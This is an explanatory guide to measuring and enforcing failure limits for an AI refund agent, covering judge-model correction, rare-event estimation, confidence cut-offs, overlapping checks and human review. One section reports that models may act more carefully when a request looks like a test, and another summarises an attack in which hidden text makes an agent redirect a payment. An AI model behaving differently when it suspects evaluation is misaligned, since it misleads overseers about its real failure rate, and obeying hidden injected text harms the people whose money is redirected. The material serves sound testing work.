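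The shop can avoid some of this testing by measuring the agent and its safeguard separately. Suppose mistaken lookups were the only way to leak a record. If the agent requests a wrong record at most once in 1,000 requests, and the account check misses at most one in 1,200 of those mistakes, at most one request in 1.2 million causes a leak, which is the shop's limit. Testing the agent on about 3,000 requests and the check on about 3,600 mistaken ones, with no failures in either test, would support these two rates. However, multiplying the rates is valid only if the check stops the agent's real mistakes as reliably as the ones in the test. Butler and Finelli make a similar objection to systems that rely on several separately written programs, arguing that no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently when the failures are this rare.

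### When an AI model does the grading

Many teams save on checking by using a judge model, an AI model that grades the outputs of another. The judge makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of wrong decisions and passes 97% of correct ones, so it raises a false alarm on the other 3%. If the agent's true error rate is 2%, a month of requests looks like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
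|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct decisions | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| All decisions | 4,740 | 95,260 | 100,000 |

The judge reports an error rate of 4.7%, more than double the true rate. Correct decisions are so common that wrongly flagging 3% of them produces more false alarms than there are real errors. The same judge would underestimate the error rate of an agent that got more than about 23% of decisions wrong, because missed errors would outnumber false alarms.

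If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the shop, this is (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, using outputs that people have also graded to estimate the judge's error rates. The paper adds a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 human grades, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score hardly ever did.

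When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the judge's true false alarm rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same reported rate of 4.74% would mean the agent gets 3.1% of decisions wrong, and at 4% it would mean 0.9%. To estimate the false alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 correct decisions.

With that many human grades, the shop may not need the judge to estimate the error rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when a corrected judge estimate is more precise than one made directly from the same number of human grades. For the shop's judge and a 2% error rate, the corrected estimate has about twice the variance of the human one, even with unlimited judging. The judge's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.4% before the judge was worth using. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judge models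 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat direct human grading there, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

A judge can still help the shop find errors. In the table, 38% of the flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions, so a clerk who reads only flagged cases will find 19 times as many errors as one who reads the same number of random cases. The team can use the flagged cases to improve the agent and a random sample graded by people to measure its error rate.

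Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the agent meets its limit. For this, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the rate the judge would report for an agent exactly at the limit. The shop's 2% becomes 4.74%, and the team subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 decisions, and people have graded 100 wrong decisions and 1,000 correct ones to measure the judge. To pass, the agent needs a reported error rate below about 3.8%. It would need a true error rate of about 0.9% to have an even chance of passing, so the judge's imperfections make the test much stricter than the limit. Feng and colleagues found that their method would perform much better if the judge's error rates were known exactly, and that all practical methods fall short of that ideal.

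After changing the agent, the team also has to measure the judge again. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when evaluators measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and apply the resulting correction to another's. On biology questions, one judge could barely tell right from wrong answers by Gemma 3 12B, but did considerably better with Qwen 2.5 7B. In one subject, using the same correction for both models put the weaker one ahead with high confidence. The models were small and the questions were multiple-choice, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. But if a new version of the refund agent writes more persuasive explanations, the judge may miss more of its errors, and the old correction would make the new version look like an improvement.

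### Estimating failures too rare to see

A judge cannot grade a failure that never occurs in the test, but researchers have proposed several ways, without waiting for such failures to happen, to estimate how often they occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if it produced none when tried once. They do this by running the query many times or by reading the probabilities the model gives to particular words. They then use the ten riskiest queries to extrapolate how the highest risk grows with the number of queries. In their model, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of that risk by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad output, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent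 has shrunk by a third, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 500.

The researchers, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a comparison across test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

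A tenfold error may be tolerable for a developer deciding whether a behaviour needs more attention. It's too large for the shop's leak limit, because the shop could have ten leaks in a year when the forecast was one. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries resemble the live ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecasts can go wrong when live use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During training, researchers repeatedly split the inputs into a small set and a large one, use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and measure the error.

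A team can also make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for the change, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose engineers alter a model so that it is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer. Each time the altered model writes that answer, they count it as one-thousandth of a failure. The average count per run estimates how often the original model would write the answer, and getting that estimate takes far fewer runs than testing the original model directly.

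In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe. This let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. They also found that testing each request once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, with randomness turned off. After 10,000 random tries per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

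Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They checked the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million, they took 128 samples from a retrained copy of the smaller of their two models. In 95% of repeated runs, the resulting estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. For one family of events in this range, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. But the two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and a fixed text event is much simpler than an agent leaking information through several tools.

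Both methods require access to the model's internals, so if the shop rents its model, only the developer could use them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead relies on its finding that a small share of inputs causes most failures. By concentrating its runs on those inputs, it needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. One of its three test models was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google offers only as a service. If the refund agent's leaks were equally concentrated, the 3.6 million cases would fall to about 23,000. That is a best case, because the paper used school maths problems with interchangeable numbers, and customers' complaints vary less predictably.

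### A certificate based on confidence scores

Levy and Perl, who want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure, also propose a way to check whether a system meets it. Their method, RoMA, needs the system's confidence scores but not its internal workings. For an image classifier in a car's emergency brake, it works like this:

1. The tester takes a photo that the classifier correctly labels "pedestrian" and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
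2. For each copy, the tester records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. The tester fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to those scores, transforming them first if necessary.
4. The tail of the curve gives the probability that an alteration would push a wrong label over a set confidence threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many photos, averages the results and adds a margin of error. If this upper bound is below the authority's limit, the system receives a certificate.

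This method lets a tester estimate the probability of a failure without having seen one. But the estimate depends on the scores following a normal distribution (a bell curve), especially far out in the tail, where there is little or no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that when testers add random typing errors to text for language models, the scores often fail the statistical check for normality, even after transformation. In one such evaluation, the method was still accurate, estimating robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is reassuring for failure rates of around 5%, but it is little evidence that the method would be accurate for rates of one in a million.

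The margin of error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it makes few assumptions. In their example, which uses a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, a tester would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ photos to make the margin as small as the limit. The 3 ÷ *n* rule, adjusted for 99% confidence, would require about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The braking system is a worked example, and nobody has yet certified a real product this way.

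The certificate also leaves out the cases that the system gets wrong from the start, because it measures only how easily small changes to correctly handled inputs cause errors. The method requires a fixed list of labels, and an agent that writes free text and operates tools doesn't choose from one. The shop could perhaps apply the method to the final choice between paying and refusing a refund, but not to leaks.

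### Many steps and many tries

An agent often takes many steps to finish a task, and small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suppose a refund takes five steps: reading the request, finding the order, checking the policy, deciding and paying. At 99% per step, the agent gets 4.9% of refunds wrong, more than twice the 2% limit. To meet that limit on a 100-step task, the agent could make an error in only about one of every 5,000 steps.

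The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent may notice an early mistake and correct it, or build on the mistake and make more. The team therefore has to measure complete tasks instead of multiplying the rates for single steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured complete tasks with ten models in 23,392 runs. On average, the models succeeded at their first attempt on 76.3% of short tasks and 52.1% of very long ones. However, the best three models each succeeded on at least 79.8% of the very long tasks, and performance on structured data extraction hardly fell with length. A team therefore cannot assume that a published rate of decline applies to its own task.

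Published figures may also be based on a much lower success rate than a product needs. For example, the headline "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. A shop that accepts 2% errors needs the length at which the agent succeeds 98% of the time, which is shorter.

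The right measure depends on whether the feature must succeed at least once in several tries or every time. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of handling any given request correctly, independently each time. Over five tries at the same request, it will succeed at least once 99.999% of the time, but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time. A programmer who can test five solutions and keep one that works cares about the higher figure, but the refund shop should care about the lower one, because customers with identical claims expect identical decisions. Repeated tries also matter for leaks, because an attacker may make many attempts. If an impostor has an independent one-in-1,000 chance on each attempt of getting the agent to reveal an address, the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is almost 10%.

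### How reliable are current agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has twelve measures for these properties, grouped by its four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What the measures cover | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same | Does the same request always get the same decision? |
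| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase a request | Does "my lamp came broken" get the same result as "the lamp I received is damaged"? |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds, and a score that combines the two | Can the shop send doubtful cases to a clerk? |
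| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | How often does it pay the wrong amount or skip an identity check? |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, which an accuracy score doesn't show. For each task, the researchers take the share of runs that succeed, double it, subtract one and square the result, then average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04, even though their accuracy is the same. The shop could have clerks handle the requests that the first agent always fails, but the second agent might fail on any request.

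The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One had 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web. The other simulated an airline's customer service, with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

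Accuracy improved much faster than reliability over those two years. Agents often failed on repeat runs of tasks they had shown they could do, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. Most agents coped well with broken tools but varied widely in handling reworded requests. Newer models' estimates of their own chances of success were more accurate on average. On the general tasks, though, those estimates were not noticeably better at separating wrong answers from right ones. The shop would need that distinction to pass doubtful cases to clerks.

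In the airline test, the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that rare but catastrophic harm is not lost in an average.

These results are better for comparing models than for setting expectations about one product. The researchers used only 26 airline tasks, which gave each agent 130 standard runs. Even if an agent had completed every run without error and the runs had been independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. The researchers also relied on an AI model to grade safety violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. For agents that act on outside systems, it suggests also measuring whether a failure can be reversed and whether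 people can keep control of the agent. It also recommends grading the whole run, since an agent may issue the right refund after opening a stranger's record.

### Why tests and real use differ

A perfectly graded test can still give the wrong rate if its cases don't match the real ones. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of simple requests wrong and 15% of complicated ones, such as an order with several discounts. If 10% of the test cases are complicated, the test shows an error rate of 1.95%, just within the limit. If 20% of real requests are complicated, the real rate is 3.4%. The team can correct for this by measuring each type of request separately and weighting the results by their shares of real traffic, but only for the types included in the test.

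The answer key may also be wrong. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore used only the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' measured accuracy significantly. In a refund test, a mistake in the key could hide a real error or cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. At a 2% limit, a handful of these mistakes in 150 cases would determine whether the feature passes.

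Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that testers could not predict its reliability in a new environment from tests in an old one. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes in formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The shop's customers will also change their behaviour once they deal with an agent. Some will write shorter messages than they would to a person, and others will learn which stories get refunds, so a test built from old letters to clerks will include neither group.

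A model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. The written reasoning of some recent models includes comments that a scenario looks artificial. Signs of a test can include invented names, tidy spelling or a customer database with only five people. If the model is more careful when these signs are present, the test will underestimate its failure rate in use. Repeating the test won't correct this, because every run contains the same signs.

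The team can make the test harder to recognise by using real past requests, with the names changed and the typing errors left in, and by connecting the agent to a realistic copy of the shop's systems. It can also compare runs in which the model's output mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though this can miss cases where the model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them. If the agent gets 1% of decisions wrong when its output mentions a test and 3% when it doesn't, the team should expect an error rate closer to 3% with customers.

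## What can a team do when the feature fails too often or too badly?

Suppose the tests show that the refund agent gets 3% of its decisions wrong, against a limit of 2%, and leaks a record once in 50,000 requests, which is 24 times its limit. The shop can switch to a better model, rewrite the agent's instructions or return to an earlier version, but it won't know how much any of these helps until it tests again. It can also reduce the damage a failure does, or have someone catch it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes this approach to systems such as self-driving cars. It says that machine-learning perception systems will never be perfect, so engineers have to design the whole system to allow for their errors.

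### The order of safeguards

The options below run from strongest to weakest:

| Safeguard | Refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | The agent no longer looks up records | Customers wait for a clerk, who can also make mistakes |
| Make the harm impossible by design | The lookup tool can open only the logged-in customer's record | Somebody else logs in as the customer |
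| Limit permissions and amounts | The agent can't refund more than the customer paid | Wrong refunds up to that amount |
| Make actions reversible | Refunds over $200 wait a day before the money leaves | Errors that nobody notices within the day |
| Check outputs | A program, a judge model or a clerk reviews decisions | Errors that the check misses |
| Warn users | A notice explains that the agent can be wrong and how to appeal | Errors that customers don't recognise |

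The top three options work whatever the model does, but the bottom three help only if a person or a system notices the failure. The order resembles the one in ISO 14971, the medical device standard.

A team doesn't have to start with the strongest safeguard for every failure, because stronger safeguards usually make the product less useful. Clumsy replies, for example, wouldn't justify shutting down the agent. Serious failures usually require several safeguards. The FAA lists eleven techniques for designing aircraft that stay safe when something breaks, including isolating systems from one another, limiting the effects of a failure and alerting the crew. It warns that one technique alone is "seldom adequate".

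### Why the leak limit needs a design change

A warning would prevent none of the agent's 24 leaks a year. A judge model that checked every reply and stopped 95% of the leaks would still let through 1.2 a year, which is above the shop's limit of one.

A better judge might bring the number below one, but the shop couldn't confirm it quickly. To meet the limit, the judge may miss at most one leak in 24. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the shop would have to see it catch about 72 leaks in a row, which would take three years at two leaks a month. Engineers could stage leaks to test it sooner, but the result would apply only if the staged leaks resembled the real ones.

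The shop can avoid the problem by changing the lookup tool. At present the agent supplies a customer number, and a separate check blocks the wrong ones. In the new design, the shop's server takes the customer's identity from the login and gives the agent access to that record alone, so the tool no longer accepts a customer number. Because the agent never receives a stranger's address, nobody can trick it into revealing one. Engineers can also test the server's code in the ordinary way.

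Companies commonly give an AI system access to a whole data store instead of the part it needs, writes Yaron Schneider, chief technology officer of the software vendor Diagrid, in TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*. He considers this fairly cheap to fix before launch and very expensive after a breach. Schneider gives no figures, and his company has an interest in the subject, but limiting a system's access to the data it needs is usual practice in computer security.

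The new tool doesn't stop every leak. A thief may have the customer's password, and the man who shares an account with his ex-wife can still ask where her lamp was delivered. For these cases, the shop can remove the agent's ability to give out addresses. Customers rarely need an agent to tell them their own address, so the agent can refer to "your saved address" without ever receiving it.

### When the agent should hand over

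The shop can't eliminate wrong refund decisions without giving up the agent, but it can send doubtful cases to clerks.

Handing a request to a clerk costs $5 more than a correct automatic decision, while a wrong automatic decision costs $50 more. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, its errors cost an average of 50 × (1 − *p*) dollars. It should therefore decide only when:

50 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 5, which means *p* ≥ 0.9

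In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of handing over to the cost of an error. Including the customer's $30 loss raises the threshold to 94%. For a $2,000 wheelchair it would be 99.75%, so clerks should decide nearly all such requests. These figures assume that clerks are always right. If they get 2% of ordinary requests wrong, handing over costs another $1 on average, and the threshold for a $50 error falls to 88%.

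Suppose the agent is at least 90% sure about 90,000 of its 100,000 monthly requests and gets 900 of those wrong. It gets 2,100 of the other 10,000 wrong, so its overall error rate is 3%. Sending those 10,000 to clerks costs $50,000. If the clerks make 200 errors, the shop avoids 1,900 errors worth $95,000, and the overall error rate falls to 1.1%. Clerks may do worse than usual on these requests because they are harder than average, but even if clerks got 10% of them wrong, the overall rate would be 1.9%.

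The agent can also try to reduce its uncertainty first. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead and should slow down until it can. The refund agent could ask for a photo of the broken lamp, which costs much less than a clerk's time.

### Rewarding a model for not guessing

The same threshold appears in a scoring rule for AI tests. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is:

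*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Answering has a positive expected score only when *p*, the chance of being correct, is greater than *t*, the confidence threshold. At *t* = 0.9, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. (The paper gives a penalty of two for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives three.) The refund agent has the same ratio of loss to gain. Compared with handing the case over, a correct decision saves the shop $5 and a wrong one loses it $45.

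Most tests do not score models this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, so a model that guessed would never score lower than one that answered "I don't know." A shop that picks its model from such a ranking may get one that rarely hands requests over. The shop can rescore the candidates on its own requests, with a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores question-answering products this way with a four-point penalty, which rewards answering only when confidence is at least 80%. The products are not told about the penalty, so their scores reflect their normal behavior.

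Telling the agent to "decide only if you are 90% sure" may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train models on confidence targets stated in the prompt. The models failed to learn different behaviour for different targets, and the paper proposes a new training method to fix this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer, and a rule outside the model discards answers that score below a threshold. With an outside rule, the shop's staff can change the threshold without retraining the model.

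The 90% threshold makes sense only if the agent is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If it reports 95% on a group of requests but gets 20% of them wrong, each automatic decision in the group costs an average of $10 in errors, twice the cost of handing it over. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in six openly available models, tested on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often. These models are well behind the current leaders, but a team should still check its agent's confidence scores against graded decisions before relying on the scores.

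### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Conformal risk control doesn't need accurate confidence scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to choose a cut-off from graded examples so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a set level. A poor score makes the agent hand over more requests but doesn't break the guarantee. For the shop's 2% limit, it works like this:

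1. Clerks establish the right decision for 1,000 recent requests. The agent decides the same requests and gives each a confidence score.
2. The team defines the loss. It is 1 if the agent decides a request itself and gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent is right or hands over.
3. For each possible cut-off, the team counts the wrong decisions that would go through, adds one, and divides by 1,001.
4. The team chooses the lowest cut-off that gives a result of 2% or less.

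| Cut-off | Requests the agent decides | Wrong decisions | (Wrong + 1) ÷ 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 3.1% |
| 75% | 980 | 22 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 965 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |

The answer here is 80%. The extra one stands for the next request, which the method assumes will be an error. If that request comes from the same mix as the other 1,000, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. At most 20 of them are errors that go through, so the next request has at most a 20 in 1,001 chance of being one of these.

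A cut-off that meets the limit may not be the one that saves the most money. The cost calculation gave a cut-off of 90%, so the shop should use 90% if the agent's scores are accurate. The guarantee also covers only the agent's decisions. At the 80% cut-off, clerks would handle 35 of the 1,000 requests, and their errors could take the total error rate just over 2%.

Chen and Li applied the method to language models solving competition maths problems in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026). Their score measures how unlikely the model found the most surprising tenth of the tokens, or word fragments, in its answer. They used 300 graded problems and a limit of 6.5%, which allowed at most 18 wrong answers through. On 300 new problems, the larger of their two models then behaved as follows when they limited the length of its output to about 4,000 tokens:

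| Share of all problems | Without the cut-off | With the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers submitted | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| Correct answers submitted | 29.3% | 16.7% |

The cut-off removed four-fifths of the wrong answers but also more than two-fifths of the correct ones. In the refund shop, those correct answers would become extra work for clerks. A score that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones would remove fewer correct answers.

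### What breaks the guarantee

The main assumption is that new cases come from the same mix as the graded ones. Kotte tested a related method that limits the error rate among the answers a model gives. When he set the cut-off on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 trials. The new datasets were also much too hard for the 10% limit, with error rates of at least 40%. Chen and Li saw a milder version when they set a cut-off for their smaller model on one set of maths problems and used it on a harder set. The cut-off let every valid answer through, and wrong answers reached 9.8% to 12.8%. The shop would therefore need to choose a new cut-off after a sale, a change in the returns policy or a model update.

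The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible samples of graded cases, so a team can follow the method correctly and still exceed the limit. In Chen and Li's experiments, 28 of 36 settings met their targets on new problems. The shop can leave some room by choosing its cut-off to meet a limit of 1.5% instead of 2%.

A stricter cut-off must also never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can be close to its maximum. The condition holds if the loss is wrong decisions as a share of all requests, because raising the cut-off can only remove some of them. It may not hold if the loss is wrong decisions as a share of those the agent makes, since a higher cut-off may remove more correct decisions than wrong ones. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun,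 Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, which is 2% of all questions but 20% of the model's answers.

When the limit applies to the share of an agent's own decisions that are wrong, Kotte gives the minimum share of requests that any method must hand over to clerks. If the agent's error rate is *m* and the limit is *a*, that minimum is (*m* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*). With a 10% error rate and a 2% limit, the agent would have to hand over at least 8.2% of requests, even if it handed over only those it would get wrong. A team can use this formula to check whether it has enough clerks before it does anything else.

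An overall limit can also hide a rare and dangerous failure. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which hidden text makes an agent change part of an action, such as the account that receives a payment. About 12% of all fields set an action's destination. If every failure fell on those fields, a 1% limit across all fields could allow about 8% of them to fail (1 ÷ 12). In one test, the overall failure rate was only 2.9%, but every attack on a destination field succeeded.

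Rahman and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each kind of field, but that requires enough examples of each. With *n* graded cases, conformal risk control can't support a limit below 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). Passwords and other credentials were so rare in their data that they never had more than 22 cases, far too few for a 1% limit. To support the shop's leak limit, clerks would have to grade about 1.2 million requests without finding a leak, so the method can't replace changing the lookup tool.

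### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding more checks lowers the failure rate less when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a judge model and a clerk each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If their mistakes are independent, the clerk misses 10% of what the model missed, so 1% of wrong refunds get past both. If the clerk instead misses half of what the model missed, 5% get past both. With 3,000 wrong refunds a month, that is 150 instead of 30.

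Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checks miss shares *a* and *b* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss:

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times *r*, so a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reach 5%.

Models are especially bad at catching their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient the model was in general. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in agents that wrote engineering software and then tested it. In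 28.5% of the failed submissions it analysed, the program and its tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

A model from another company helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

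*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer judges. It compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may arise only because the models applied the grading scale more strictly than the human raters did. Even so, a refund team that paid for a second judge would see little improvement.

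Gorbett and colleagues explain why changing the supplier makes little difference. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model represented a claim as true. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, this would reduce the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving one check's miss rate to 5% would reduce it slightly more, to 2.9%. A team should therefore consider how accurate a check is before considering how different it is from the other check.

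A check by the same model can still be useful if it has different information or a narrower task. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a checker can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on one claim, or look up a source that the agent didn't use. For example, a checker that opens the current returns policy and checks only the deadline may catch an error that the agent missed while handling the whole request. But an agent may find an error and still fail to fix it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten coding agents checked their work more than 99% of the time and were usually right when they found an error, but they repaired only about half of the errors they found.

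The most independent check is often ordinary code, such as a program that compares the refund with the price paid or looks for an earlier payment on the same order. For judgements that code can't make, the shop can look for contradictions by asking two judge models whether a return is within the deadline and, separately, whether it is past the deadline. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, and the shop can detect it without having a clerk find the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of questions to estimate the minimum number of errors that two models share. The method misses errors when both models are consistently wrong.

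### What human reviewers catch

Clerks can review only a selection of the decisions. If checking a decision takes as long as making it, a shop that wants every decision reviewed would do better to have clerks decide all the requests themselves. The value of the review depends on how many errors the clerks recognise.

People and models can also miss the same errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and AI models checking written reasoning both found a missing premise harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented fact. A judge model and then a clerk could therefore both miss that a refund decision ignores the customer's second message, which explained that the lamp was a present. A clerk who reads the customer's messages before the agent's explanation is more likely to catch the omission.

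Reviewers also disagree with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch report that one human rater gave the same grade as the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time, across six sets of texts such as chatbot conversations and student essays. Grading on a scale is harder than deciding whether a refund is valid, so clerks may agree more often, but the shop shouldn't assume that they catch nearly every error. It can estimate how many they catch by slipping 100 decisions it knows are wrong into their normal work. If they catch 70, the true share they catch is probably between 61% and 79%.

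False alarms add to the cost. When the agent gets 2% of decisions wrong, the shop's judge model flags 4,740 decisions a month, and only 1,800 of them are errors. Having clerks review them all costs $23,700, of which $14,700 goes on decisions that were right. Suppose the clerks recognise 70% of the real errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions:

| | Decisions | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
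| Errors corrected | 1,260 | $63,000 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 59 | −$2,950 |
| Cost of review | 4,740 | −$23,700 |
| Net saving | | $36,350 |

The review reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.8%, and it is worth paying for. But 740 of the original errors remain, including 540 that a clerk looked at and approved.

A check for leaks would overwhelm the clerks with false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of replies, they would see about 1,000 false alarms a month and at most two real leaks. Aviation regulators assume that an overloaded crew can't be relied on, and a clerk who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one. The shop would also have to hold back every flagged reply until a clerk had read it, because an alarm can't prevent the harm once the customer has seen the address.

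## How is the limit enforced at release and afterwards?

Even if the new lookup tool and the hand-overs to clerks bring the refund agent within its limits, a rewritten instruction, a new returns policy or an updated model can push it over them again. The shop has to decide in advance who will act when that happens and what they will do. Large software companies use a method called an error budget, which they developed for outages. It needs some changes before it suits wrong answers.

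### Google's error budget

Google judges its product developers largely on how fast they deliver new features, and its reliability engineers on how reliable the service is. Developers therefore want to release new versions quickly, and the engineers want to slow releases down. Google observes that the two groups usually reach an informal compromise, but that nobody can show it is better than the result of one side negotiating more skilfully.

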